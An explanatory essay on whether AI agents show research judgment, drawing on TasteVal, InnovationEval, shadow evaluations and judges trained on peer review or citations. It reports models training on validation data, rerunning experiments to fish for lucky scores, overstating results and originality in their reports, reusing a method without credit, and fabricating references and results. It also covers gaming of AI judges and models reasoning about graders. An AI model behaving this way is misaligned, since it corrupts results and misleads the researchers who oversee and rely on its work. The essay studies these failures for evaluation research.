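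## Research judgment on problems that have a score

A trustworthy score shows how an experiment turned out, but a researcher still has to decide whether the result means anything and what to try next. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, call this skill research taste, and they also include the ability to pick problems worth solving. Their benchmark fixes the problem in advance, so it measures only what they call experimental taste, the skill of designing experiments and interpreting their results. Because every problem has a clear numerical score, the benchmark comes close to directly testing whether such a score is enough for AI to do good research.

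### Separating judgment from programming

In most tests of AI research, an agent with a good idea can fail because of a bug in its code. Jaffe and Sherburn avoid this by splitting the work between two agents. The model under test is the Researcher, which plans experiments but can't write or run their code. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, does the programming. Each experiment goes through the same steps:

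1. The Researcher describes an experiment in ordinary language.
2. A monitoring model rejects the description if it is too vague or dictates how to write the code.
3. The Coder implements exactly what the description specifies. It doesn't know whether a person or a model wrote it.
4. The Coder scores the result on a validation set and a hidden test set, then writes a report.
5. Another monitor makes sure that the report contains no test scores or research advice.
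6. The Researcher reads the report, which includes the validation score, and plans the next experiment.

A run ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first. Only the chip's working time counts towards the 40 hours, so only the 120-hour total limits the Researcher's thinking time.

The eight tasks include choosing pre-training data, training language models and modelling human preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that future models can't learn the answers, but they published one task they had left out of the benchmark. In that task, the Researcher selects 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages. The Coder trains a model with 33.5 million parameters on the selection and measures its loss on clean text, giving every language equal weight.

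The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu. With equal shares, each language would get about 55 million tokens, and the model would train on the Zulu text more than four times. The Researcher must judge whether that much repetition is worthwhile, which pages are junk, and how much of the 40 hours to spend finding out.

For comparison, 24 human experts worked under the same limits and with the same Coder. They had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field before starting, and none could use AI to plan experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. Models made six attempts per task and were scored on their average result, so this part of the design favours the humans.

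### The compute multiplier

Jaffe and Sherburn measure experimental taste by how much computing a Researcher needs to reach a given score:

compute multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needs / GPU-hours the model needs

If the expert's final score after 40 hours is 1 and a model reaches 1 after 20 hours, the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model does worse than the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. If the expert passed that score after 10 hours, the model's multiplier would be 10/40 = 0.25. A geometric mean combines the multipliers across attempts and tasks, so a multiplier of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another would average 1.

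A separate performance multiplier does not account for time. It places the final test score on a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the expert gets 1. If the model in the example kept improving and finished with a performance multiplier of 1.5, its compute multiplier would still be 2.

Direct comparison with experts doesn't work well for models far above or below them. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the results into human terms. These are some of the 20 models they tested:

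| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% confidence interval | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.14 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.21 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16 to 0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.31 to 1.09 | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | 1.01 |
| Best human expert | 1 | | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69 to 2.33 | 1.11 |
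| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table that clearly beat the experts. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can vary enormously from task to task. Opus 5.5 refused one task, but scoring everyone on the other seven barely changes its result. Its runs cost $282 on average, including the Coder and the chip, while the experts' runs cost $9,123, mostly in salaries. With an equal budget, the model might have done better.

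The multiplier applies to experiments run one after another. A Researcher with a multiplier of 2 reaches the expert's score in half the time on the same chip. That doesn't mean it could do the same work in the same time with half the chips, because a longer series of experiments gives more chances to learn from earlier results.

Splitting the work between two agents doesn't seem to have hurt the models' results. When Opus 4.8 did both the planning and the programming, its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 in the main test. It ran about three times as many training runs but scored its work half as often, and it was slightly more likely to act on random changes in the validation score.

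### Why the multiplier accelerated but final scores didn't

Until December 2025, the best models' compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0). The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant change in its growth rate.

Both trends can be true because experts make quick progress at first and then slow down. A multiplier of 0.07 for o1 means that an expert needed about three hours to match its final score. By the same calculation, an expert needed about five hours to match GPT-5, 11 to match GPT-5.2 and 34 to match Opus 4.8. The multiplier rose by 0.31 both from o1 to GPT-5 and from GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.8, but the expert's time rose by two hours in the first case and 22 hours in the second. These figures are rough because they are averages over very different tasks.

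A simple formula shows the same effect near the expert's level. Suppose that an expert's score after h hours is:

score = (h / 40)^0.2

A model with a compute multiplier of m gets as much from each hour as the expert gets from m hours.

| Compute multiplier | Hours to reach the expert's final score | Model's score after 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 40 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 1.15 |
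| 4 | 10 | 1.32 |
| 8 | 5 | 1.52 |

Each doubling of the multiplier improves the final score by 15%, so it takes five doublings to double the score. At three months per doubling of the multiplier, the score doubles in 15 months, close to the 14.6 that Jaffe and Sherburn measured.

So models may have kept improving at a steady rate, and the acceleration in December 2025 may have appeared because they reached the part of the curve where an expert needs many more hours of experiments to get a slightly better score. Comparing the newest models with Opus 5.0 doesn't remove this effect, since Opus 5.0's progress presumably slows too. The saved hours are still real, and an AI company with too few chips would value them. But a company that wanted results beyond what its experts could reach would learn more from the slower trend.

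Recent models also make better use of long runs. 43% of Fable 5.1's runs still improved their test score after the first 30 GPU-hours, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. Older models such as o1 often found one working solution and spent the rest of the budget adjusting its settings.

### Hiding the metric

Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that are easy to check. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and has little noise, and the validation data resemble the test data. To find out how much the models depend on easy checking, they made harder versions of four tasks. In these versions, the Researcher knew that someone would score its work, but it couldn't see the validation data, its scores or how the scoring worked.

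With the metric hidden, the multiplier of Opus 5.0 on these tasks fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both fell by more than half, but with only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had worked with the metric visible and would presumably have done worse without it too, so the results probably understate how well the models would do against people under the same conditions.

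Both models responded by building their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data for testing, and the resulting scores often predicted the real ones poorly. In the multilingual task, for example, a test made from the raw web pages would reward a model for predicting cookie notices, but the real test uses clean text.

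If the drop is real, it is smaller than sceptics might expect. At the recent rate, halving the multiplier is equivalent to losing about three months of progress. But the hidden metric was still a fixed number, and a model could make a good guess at what it measured. Jaffe and Sherburn avoided making the descriptions so vague that success would depend on luck.

### Noise, cheating and prediction

The models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was significant. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. It also put several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually tested one change at a time. It seldom stopped an experiment early unless it found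 a bug. The best human runs included about 49 proposed experiments, roughly twice as many as the leading models' runs.

This weakness evidently didn't stop the best models from matching the experts on tasks with little noise. It would matter more where a typical gain is no larger than the difference between two runs with different random seeds, as in much of pre-training.

Cheating was rare. After each run, an auditing agent using Opus 5.5 searched the records for submissions that broke the rules, and Jaffe and Sherburn checked every case it flagged. They discarded confirmed cheats and scored the best valid submission instead. They found no cheating in the final submissions of Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.0. Training on the validation set was the most common fault, accounting for a third of all invalid submissions.

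The low rate of cheating is probably due largely to the set-up. Opus 4.6 cheated in 2% of its TasteVal runs, but PostTrainBench's judge flagged 12 of its 84 runs on that benchmark. In TasteVal, the Researcher can't touch the code or the test data, and a monitor reads every plan before the Coder acts on it. The models may also have suspected that someone would check their work. Jaffe and Sherburn examined 16 Fable 5.1 runs for this. In about half of them, the model discussed a possible grader, and it often chose the strictest reading of the rules to avoid disqualification.

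Jaffe and Sherburn also tested how well models could predict results. They took 1,173 experiments from earlier runs and had models predict each validation score from the experiment's description and the results so far. They divided each error by the typical change from one score to the next in that run. Guessing the previous score gave an average error of 0.608. They estimated that even a perfect forecaster would have an error of about 0.211, based on repeating 24 experiments nine times each with new seeds.

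The best models have closed about half of that gap, which puts their error near 0.41. On the current trend, they would close 90% of it around October 2030. Prediction has improved much more gradually than the compute multiplier has grown, so better forecasts probably explain only part of that growth.

More thinking may help too. In one test, Opus 5.0 had to write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current experiment finished first. It began to record numerical predictions in advance and to set conditions for abandoning an experiment. Its multiplier rose by 38% and its cost by 53%, but the confidence interval for the gain in the multiplier includes zero.

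### Tuning and invention

A high multiplier could come from discovering new methods or from making better use of old ones. To distinguish these, Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and put 540 of the models' chosen submissions into four classes:

| Class | What the submission does |
|---|---|
| Tuned | Follows a known recipe, perhaps with different settings |
| Composed | Combines known techniques in a way that nobody has published |
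| Modified | Changes the structure of at least one known technique |
| Invented | Includes at least one part that does not exist in the literature |

None of the 540 counted as invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs, including failed ones. Most submissions from runs with a multiplier below 0.5 were tuned, and most from better runs were composed. Modified submissions were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the human experts' submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% were composed, 8% were modified and none were invented.

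The lack of invention therefore doesn't distinguish models from people. It suggests that skilfully combining known techniques is the best way to get a high score in 40 GPU-hours, and perhaps that the tasks are too short for anyone to develop a new idea. A model also assigned the labels, and many published papers might fail the standard of "does not exist in the literature".

Other benchmarks give similar results. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 solutions, the best of three attempts by each model at each task. Claude Opus 4.8 classified them, and after a manual review only three (1.2%) counted as novel. When agents departed from standard techniques, they had more often exploited a loophole in the scoring than found a new method that worked.

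Reusing known methods can still beat the best human result. In *When AI Designs AI* (2026), an agent using Claude Code and an Opus model worked on six established problems without access to reference papers.

| Task | Best human result | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying bird species (higher is better) | 0.931 | 0.936 |
| Recognising emotions in text (higher is better) | 0.552 | 0.555 |
| Classifying papers in a citation network (higher is better) | 0.780 | 0.746 |
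| Predicting links between proteins (higher is better) | 0.766 | 0.649 |
| Forecasting transformer temperatures (lower is better) | 0.375 | 0.505 |
| Forecasting weather (lower is better) | 0.217 | 0.252 |

The agent was slightly ahead on images and text and well behind on most of the rest. This may be because developers have released strong general models for images and text, which an agent can adapt to get a good score. There are fewer such models for networks and time series, so a specialised method matters more.

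MLS-Bench has 140 research tasks in 12 fields and was designed to require better methods, not just higher scores. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *代码榜刷满分，AI科研却撞墙？* (2026), the results of even the strongest models on it are not encouraging, although AI has broken some human records through extensive trial and error.

Good predictions don't guarantee understanding either. *EurekaBench* (2026) contains 26 long tasks from fields including neuroscience, chemistry and computer science. Agents have to find a mechanism that explains a set of observations, and are scored separately on the accuracy of their predictions and on the scientific insights that follow from the mechanism. The strongest agents predicted about as accurately as human scientists but scored much lower on insight.

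### Rediscovering a published method

Testing for invention is difficult partly because nobody knows in advance whether a problem has an undiscovered solution. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) distinguishes ideas that are new to the agent from ideas that are new compared with every documented human solution. A tester can study the first kind by choosing a method that people have already discovered but the model has never seen. The tester then knows that a solution exists and how much it improves the score.

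Epoch AI used this approach in InnovationEval, which Owen and Bye (2026) describe in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Epoch AI chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent post-training technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. It then asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the SDPO paper, to develop a new technique that beat a strong existing method. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

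Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO's improvement. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it, apparently by copying earlier methods it had access to. But Sol's technique made each training step much slower, which made learning more from each step less useful. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of training time and left out gains that broke the spirit of the task, Sol achieved only 15% of the improvement and Fable 5 achieved none.

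Both models reported better results than they had achieved. When they ran out of ideas, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both reports also overstated how original their methods were. A company using such agents would have to check every result, which would use up some of the time the agents saved.

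Owen and Bye also tested newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without acknowledging the source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither model matched the original result, and Fable 5 also fell short when given the paper's text. So even when the agents knew the idea, they had trouble making it work, which requires judging whether a poor early result comes from the idea or from a mistake in implementing it.

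*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) used a similar design with older models. It took five papers that major conferences had singled out in 2025, kept the data, scoring programs and existing methods, and removed each paper's own method. An agent using GPT-5 had one GPU for up to 24 hours per run. The agent beat the existing methods in only one of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the smaller tasks on average. It made little progress after about nine hours. It tended to rush, rely too much on weak ideas and have trouble managing parallel experiments.

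In its one success, the agent also beat the paper's own method for explaining a model's predictions about time series. Agents using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable. Low reliability matters less in settings such as search, where a developer can keep the best of many runs and confirm it with fresh tests.

### Why the results differ

The best models do better than experts on TasteVal but fall far short of a single paper on InnovationEval. Several differences between the tests could explain this.

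| | TasteVal | InnovationEval | ResearchGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per run | 40 H100-hours | 3,000 GPU-hours | One GPU for up to 24 hours |
| Starting point | A deliberately weak solution | A strong existing method | Published methods |
| Human comparison | The best of at least two experts with the same budget | A published method | Award-winning or highlighted papers |
| Need for a new method | None | A technique new to the model | A replacement for the missing method |
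| Main result | Best model 2.3 times as efficient as the expert | 15% of the human gain after adjustment | Existing methods beaten in one of 15 runs |

The models' weakness explains only part of the shortfall. GPT-5.6 Sol had a multiplier of 0.59 in TasteVal, so there was no reason to expect it to match a successful paper. GPT-5, which ResearchGym used, was weaker still at 0.12. But GPT-6 Astra's multiplier of 1.60 put it ahead of the best expert attempts in TasteVal, though not by a statistically significant margin. It still couldn't match SDPO, even with some knowledge of how SDPO works.

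The starting point probably matters more. A weak solution, like MLGym's baselines, leaves plenty of room for improvement with known techniques. A strong existing method already includes many of these techniques, so improving on it requires finding something its developers missed, and adjusting the settings may bring almost no gain.

InnovationEval's budget of 3,000 GPU-hours is 75 times TasteVal's, but each experiment may also need far more compute. The leading models in TasteVal proposed about 24 experiments per run, or one for every 1.7 GPU-hours. If a post-training experiment took 100 GPU-hours, InnovationEval's budget would allow only 30. The agent would then get little more feedback than in TasteVal, on a harder problem, and would take much longer to discover each mistake.

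The models' weakness at judging significance did far more damage in InnovationEval than in TasteVal. TasteVal bases its results on a hidden test set and low-noise scores, so models gain little by repeating a run until the score is good by chance. In InnovationEval, their habit of neglecting random variation let them make a useless method look successful.

The human comparison is also much harder to match in InnovationEval. Owen and Bye compared the agents with a method that had already succeeded, not with researchers newly given the same problem. Most research ideas fail, and the failures rarely become well-known papers. If ten capable teams had started from the same method with 3,000 GPU-hours each, perhaps none would have found anything as good as SDPO. TasteVal avoids this problem because its experts faced the same task as the agents under the same limits, and the experts didn't invent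 anything. InnovationEval also covers only one discovery so far, and the agents might have found a different paper easier to match.

A fairer test of invention would give human teams and agents the same strong starting method, the same computing power and several weeks. Nobody seems to have run one at a large scale. The nearest substitute is the experience of researchers who already use agents to develop real models. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI's specialists still attribute the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra mostly to people. Researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas, while some in pre-training said they had developed theirs together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the agent had suggested important ideas. Pre-training has the clearest score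 of the three fields, so one would expect agents to contribute ideas there first, but a few researchers' recollections are weak evidence of such a pattern.

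## Research judgment on problems without a score

In TasteVal and InnovationEval, the testers chose the problem and decided how to measure success before the agent began. Researchers normally have to make those choices themselves. Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *TastyBench*, call skill at choosing a problem strategic taste and skill at choosing how to approach it tactical taste. Strategic taste is harder to verify, because the result of an experiment seldom shows whether a different problem would have been a better use of the time.

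### Theories that took centuries to test

Dwarkesh Patel doubts that reinforcement learning can teach AI to make major conceptual discoveries, because it can take decades or centuries to find out which theory is right. For example, if the Earth moves around the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift over the year, an effect called stellar parallax. Ancient Greek astronomers saw no shift and rejected the idea that the Earth moves. The shift was too small for anyone to measure until Friedrich Bessel did so in 1838.

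Early measurements can even favour the wrong theory. When Copernicus put the Sun at the centre in 1543, his circular orbits predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's Earth-centred system, which astronomers had spent centuries correcting. A program that rewarded accurate predictions would have rejected Copernicus's theory in favour of Ptolemy's.

Patel's other example concerns two planets that strayed from the paths Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune almost exactly where he had calculated it would be. Astronomers explained Mercury's path the same way and searched for a planet they called Vulcan, but it didn't exist. In 1915 Einstein's general relativity explained Mercury's path. Patel argues that nobody could have known beforehand which search would succeed.

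AI research has two advantages over astronomy. Its experiments usually take hours or weeks, and researchers often want better performance rather than an explanation. Anyone in 1543 who only wanted to know where Mars would be a month later was right to use Ptolemy's system, and a company that wants a cheaper training run can adopt a method without knowing why it works. Patel's argument has little force for choices like these.

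The argument is stronger when an idea's benefits or faults appear late. For example, Kaplan and colleagues' mistaken advice about model size went uncorrected for two years. That is less time than it took to detect stellar parallax, but far too long to wait for a training reward.

AI researchers also face the problem of Neptune and Vulcan whenever a promising idea fails its first test. In InnovationEval, Fable 5.1 abandoned SDPO, a method that works. But persistence isn't always right either, and an agent can't determine from early experiment scores whether to continue.

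Patel concludes that science needs stubborn people who keep unpopular ideas alive. In 1815, for example, William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all elements were whole numbers. His followers held on to the idea even though chlorine's weight was measured at about 35.5. Almost a century later, scientists discovered that chlorine is a mixture of isotopes with different weights. Reinforcement learning may discourage such stubbornness, since Si et al. and Zou et al. each found that training made a model's ideas less varied.

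### What makes an experiment informative

Oly Sourbut, who has written about exploration in AI, describes research taste as a learned sense of which experiments will be informative. Researchers acquire it mostly through experience in a particular field, and it goes out of date as the field changes. If he is right, how well an experiment turns out is a poor measure of whether it was worth running, because a bad result can be as informative as a good one.

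The value of information, a standard idea in economics, makes this precise. Suppose a company can train its next model with its usual design or a new one. The new design has a 30% chance of making the model better by 10 units and a 70% chance of making it worse by 10. If the company has to choose without more evidence, the expected gain from switching is:

0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4

It would therefore keep its usual design and gain nothing. A small experiment that reveals whether the new design works would let the company switch only when switching helps, so before subtracting its cost the experiment is worth:

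0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3

But 70% of the time, this experiment will show that the new design is worse. An agent rewarded for measured improvements would get no reward, so it would learn to prefer a minor adjustment that reliably gains 0.1. To reward the experiment properly, the developer would have to know the odds in advance and what the company would have done without the result. They could estimate the odds from many similar decisions, but the most important research decisions rarely have close precedents.

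### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that have no automatic score, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They found two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference, that were not yet public. They gave an agent the central question of each paper, and the paper's authors then reviewed the agent's work as if it were a conference submission.

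One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables receives data unlike the data it was built for. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8, which nearly matched the best experts in TasteVal. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, separate credit for GPUs, and full internet access.

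| Criterion | Personas paper | Tables paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents didn't fail at engineering. They fixed faulty GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers with almost no help. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in an endless series of errors. The original authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. Kirgis and colleagues trace the poor results to five later failures:

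- The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires. They tested their ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data and presented the weak negative results as important findings.
- They responded to criticism without creativity. When AI reviewers pointed out basic flaws, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats but didn't redesign the research.
- They didn't start again when an approach failed. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. With 110 hours left, it settled on arguing that no such detector could exist.
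- They managed their resources badly. Both agents left more than half of their language-model budget unspent, and the personas agent settled on a method after five hours although it had planned to explore for 42.
- They lost track of their instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for the conference to reject them without review.

After only a few failed attempts, the agent concluded that success was impossible in general. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper on tables, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

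Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. Their agents began with ambitious claims and withdrew them when the evidence was weak, whereas the agents in InnovationEval repeated runs until one scored well by chance. The difference may be due to Kirgis and colleagues' agents having no score to raise, although the two tests also differed in many other ways.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, so they may have been harsher than ordinary reviewers. Some of the study's researchers are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan say they want people who disagree with them to help design future tests.

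The agents also weren't compared with humans working under the same limits. A capable researcher new to the question might not have produced a NeurIPS paper in six days either. But a person could have recognised that the work wasn't ready, and the instructions didn't give the agents the option of submitting nothing.

The failures don't seem specific to one model. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables using GPT-5.6 Sol and a different agent program, and saw most of the same problems. This agent did find a real dataset for its tests, but it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days. Newer models score much higher on TasteVal, but nobody has yet reported how they do in a shadow evaluation.

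### Peer review

Shadow evaluations are too slow to provide training rewards because an expert may need days to review a single paper. So researchers have looked for judgments that already exist or that a model can make quickly.

Peer reviewers already judge thousands of papers a year. The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI, proposes an idea, tests it and writes a paper about the results. Its developers submitted three papers written by its second version for blind review at a workshop of ICLR 2025, another leading AI conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand.

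This shows that an agent can write a paper that passes a round of review, but peer review is too noisy to show much more. NeurIPS had two separate committees judge the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee. Suppose that a weak paper has a 20% chance of acceptance. The chance that at least one of three such papers gets in is:

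1 − 0.8³ = 49%

With ten papers it is 89%. A developer can therefore submit many papers and report only the successes.

Human peer review couldn't serve directly as a training reward, because decisions take months and a single training run might produce thousands of papers. Even if reviewers could keep up, the training would reward whatever persuades a busy reader who doesn't check the details.

### AI reviewers

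An AI reviewer solves the problem of speed, and the first version of The AI Scientist already included one. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a later example, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, score 100 papers that ICLR had accepted and 100 that it had rejected. This reviewer reads only the manuscript. It gave the accepted papers an average of 5.59 out of 10 and the rejected papers 5.34, while human reviewers gave them 6.54 and 5.02. The comparison favors the human reviewers, because ICLR based its decisions partly on their scores. But the AI reviewer's scores also vary a good deal within each group. If they follow bell curves, a randomly chosen accepted paper would outscore a randomly chosen rejected one only about 60% of the time.

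Zhang and colleagues then had three agents write 117 papers across 13 areas of computer science. The Stanford reviewer scored every paper. The three agents also reviewed all the papers, with access to the code and logs, and two of the researchers checked each paper by hand.

| Agent | Score from the manuscript | Score with code and logs | Papers that didn't match their code or results | Papers with fabricated references | Papers with too little evidence |
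|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% | 82% |

Claude Code's papers scored slightly higher on average than human submissions to ICLR when reviewers saw only the manuscript. When reviewers could also see the code and logs, Claude Code's lead over Codex shrank from 0.52 points to 0.09. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference.

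Scores from a reviewer that reads only the manuscript would be dangerous to use as a training reward. The reviewer can't tell an invented result from a real one, so training would favour made-up results whenever the real ones were less impressive.

Access to the code and logs makes part of the job almost verifiable. A program can compare each number in a paper with the saved results and look up every reference. A developer could then subtract points for mismatches. The agent must not be able to edit the logs, or it could falsify them too.

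These checks show whether a paper is honest but not whether it was worth writing. An agent could satisfy them with small, safe experiments. Codex had the fewest mismatches, but 41% of its papers presented too little evidence. Both kinds of AI reviewer credited papers for candidly reporting negative results, which Zhang and colleagues say human reviewers would not count as a strength. Training on such reviews might produce more papers like those in the shadow evaluations, which reported unambitious failures in detail.

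The results for AI reviewers were more encouraging in the shadow evaluations. The agents' own reviewing program, which could see only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision and raised many of the same objections as the original authors. Kirgis and colleagues infer that models may be better at judging research than at doing it, a difference that reinforcement learning could exploit. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally accurate. The reviewing program also mixed the most serious flaws with minor ones, and mostly rated the papers weak rejects when the experts rejected them outright.

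### Expert preferences

Developers could instead train a judge on the opinions of experienced researchers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models predict such opinions about proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and four researchers from a group of ten rated each one. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings.

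Before the discussions, the researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. If one proposal in each pair really is better and researchers make independent mistakes, each researcher picks the better one about 62% of the time. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs for which a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had rated one proposal at least two points higher on a five-point scale. Agreement on the 92 pairs in the final test was about 77%, which corresponds to picking the better proposal about 87% of the time. Some of that improvement comes from dropping the difficult pairs, where good judgment probably matters most.

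The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the 92 pairs. Chance typically moves a score on that many pairs by about five points, so this result is only just distinguishable from guessing. No other model was clearly better than chance.

A judge trained to imitate expert preferences could provide a reward, as in the older method that RLVR replaced. But labeling the 92 pairs took about 90 hours of researchers' work, based on the times Baig and colleagues give for rating and discussion. The judge would also learn to predict which proposals researchers like, not which would work, because nobody ran these proposals to find out.

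The models' errors suggest how an agent might exploit such a judge. Changing the order of two proposals could move a model's estimate by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question that prompted them, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on 18 affected pairs rose by 17 points. An agent trained against this judge could raise its reward by repeating the question's wording throughout its proposal.

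### Rubrics

A rubric replaces an overall opinion with a list of criteria. The criteria for a research plan might be that it includes a strong baseline, uses more than one dataset and states what result would count against the hypothesis. A language model can apply the list to thousands of plans, and the resulting score allows partial credit, which suits GRPO. In one of Baig and colleagues' tests, showing Fable 5 the researchers' rubric raised its agreement with them from 46% to 60%. The rubric made little difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's agreement.

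A rubric could reward an agent for avoiding common mistakes, such as the hand-picked data in the shadow evaluations. It is less suitable for choosing between two competent plans, because both may satisfy every criterion. An agent can also learn to mention each item without doing anything useful about it. The clinical-notes model did something similar when it invented vital signs to make its notes look complete. A rubric based on a successful paper may also penalise a different approach that would have worked just as well.

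### Citations

Citations offer far more data than expert ratings. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had received significantly more citations than the other. They used GRPO to train a model called Scientific Judge to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. The correct answer is known, so this part of the training has a verifiable reward.

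The accuracy of the judge based on Qwen3-30B rose from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. An answer counted only if the model chose the same paper regardless of which came first. On papers from 2025, which are newer than the training data, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.1%. The judge also became better at predicting which of two ICLR submissions had higher review scores. Most of the improvement remained when both papers in a pair were connected to the same professor, so the judge wasn't merely recognising famous laboratories.

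Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train Scientific Thinker, a model that reads a paper and proposes a follow-up idea. The judge compares every idea in a group with every other, and each idea's reward is:

reward = comparisons won / (number of ideas − 1)

Suppose four ideas win 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons. Their rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and GRPO gives them advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The advantages would be the same whether all four ideas were excellent or useless. Ranking ideas against each other avoids the problem of groups from which the model learns nothing, but it also strongly reinforces the best of four bad ideas.

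Three other language models preferred the trained 30-billion-parameter Thinker's ideas over those of the original model 81.5% of the time. When Tong and colleagues instead trained the Thinker against a judge that had not been trained on citations, the figure was still 73.0%. Much of the gain therefore came from training against any language-model judge, and possibly from learning what such judges like. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the ideas.

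Tong and colleagues used citations as a reward. Citations measure popularity as well as quality, so an agent could do well by choosing fashionable topics and writing abstracts that promise a lot. They also arrive slowly for work that is ahead of its time. Mahajan and colleagues suspect that citations are a flawed measure of taste. They tested whether frontier models could predict how quickly papers gain citations, and found them bad at it. Tong and colleagues did not find this on their own task, which was probably easier because it used pairs of papers with large differences in citations.

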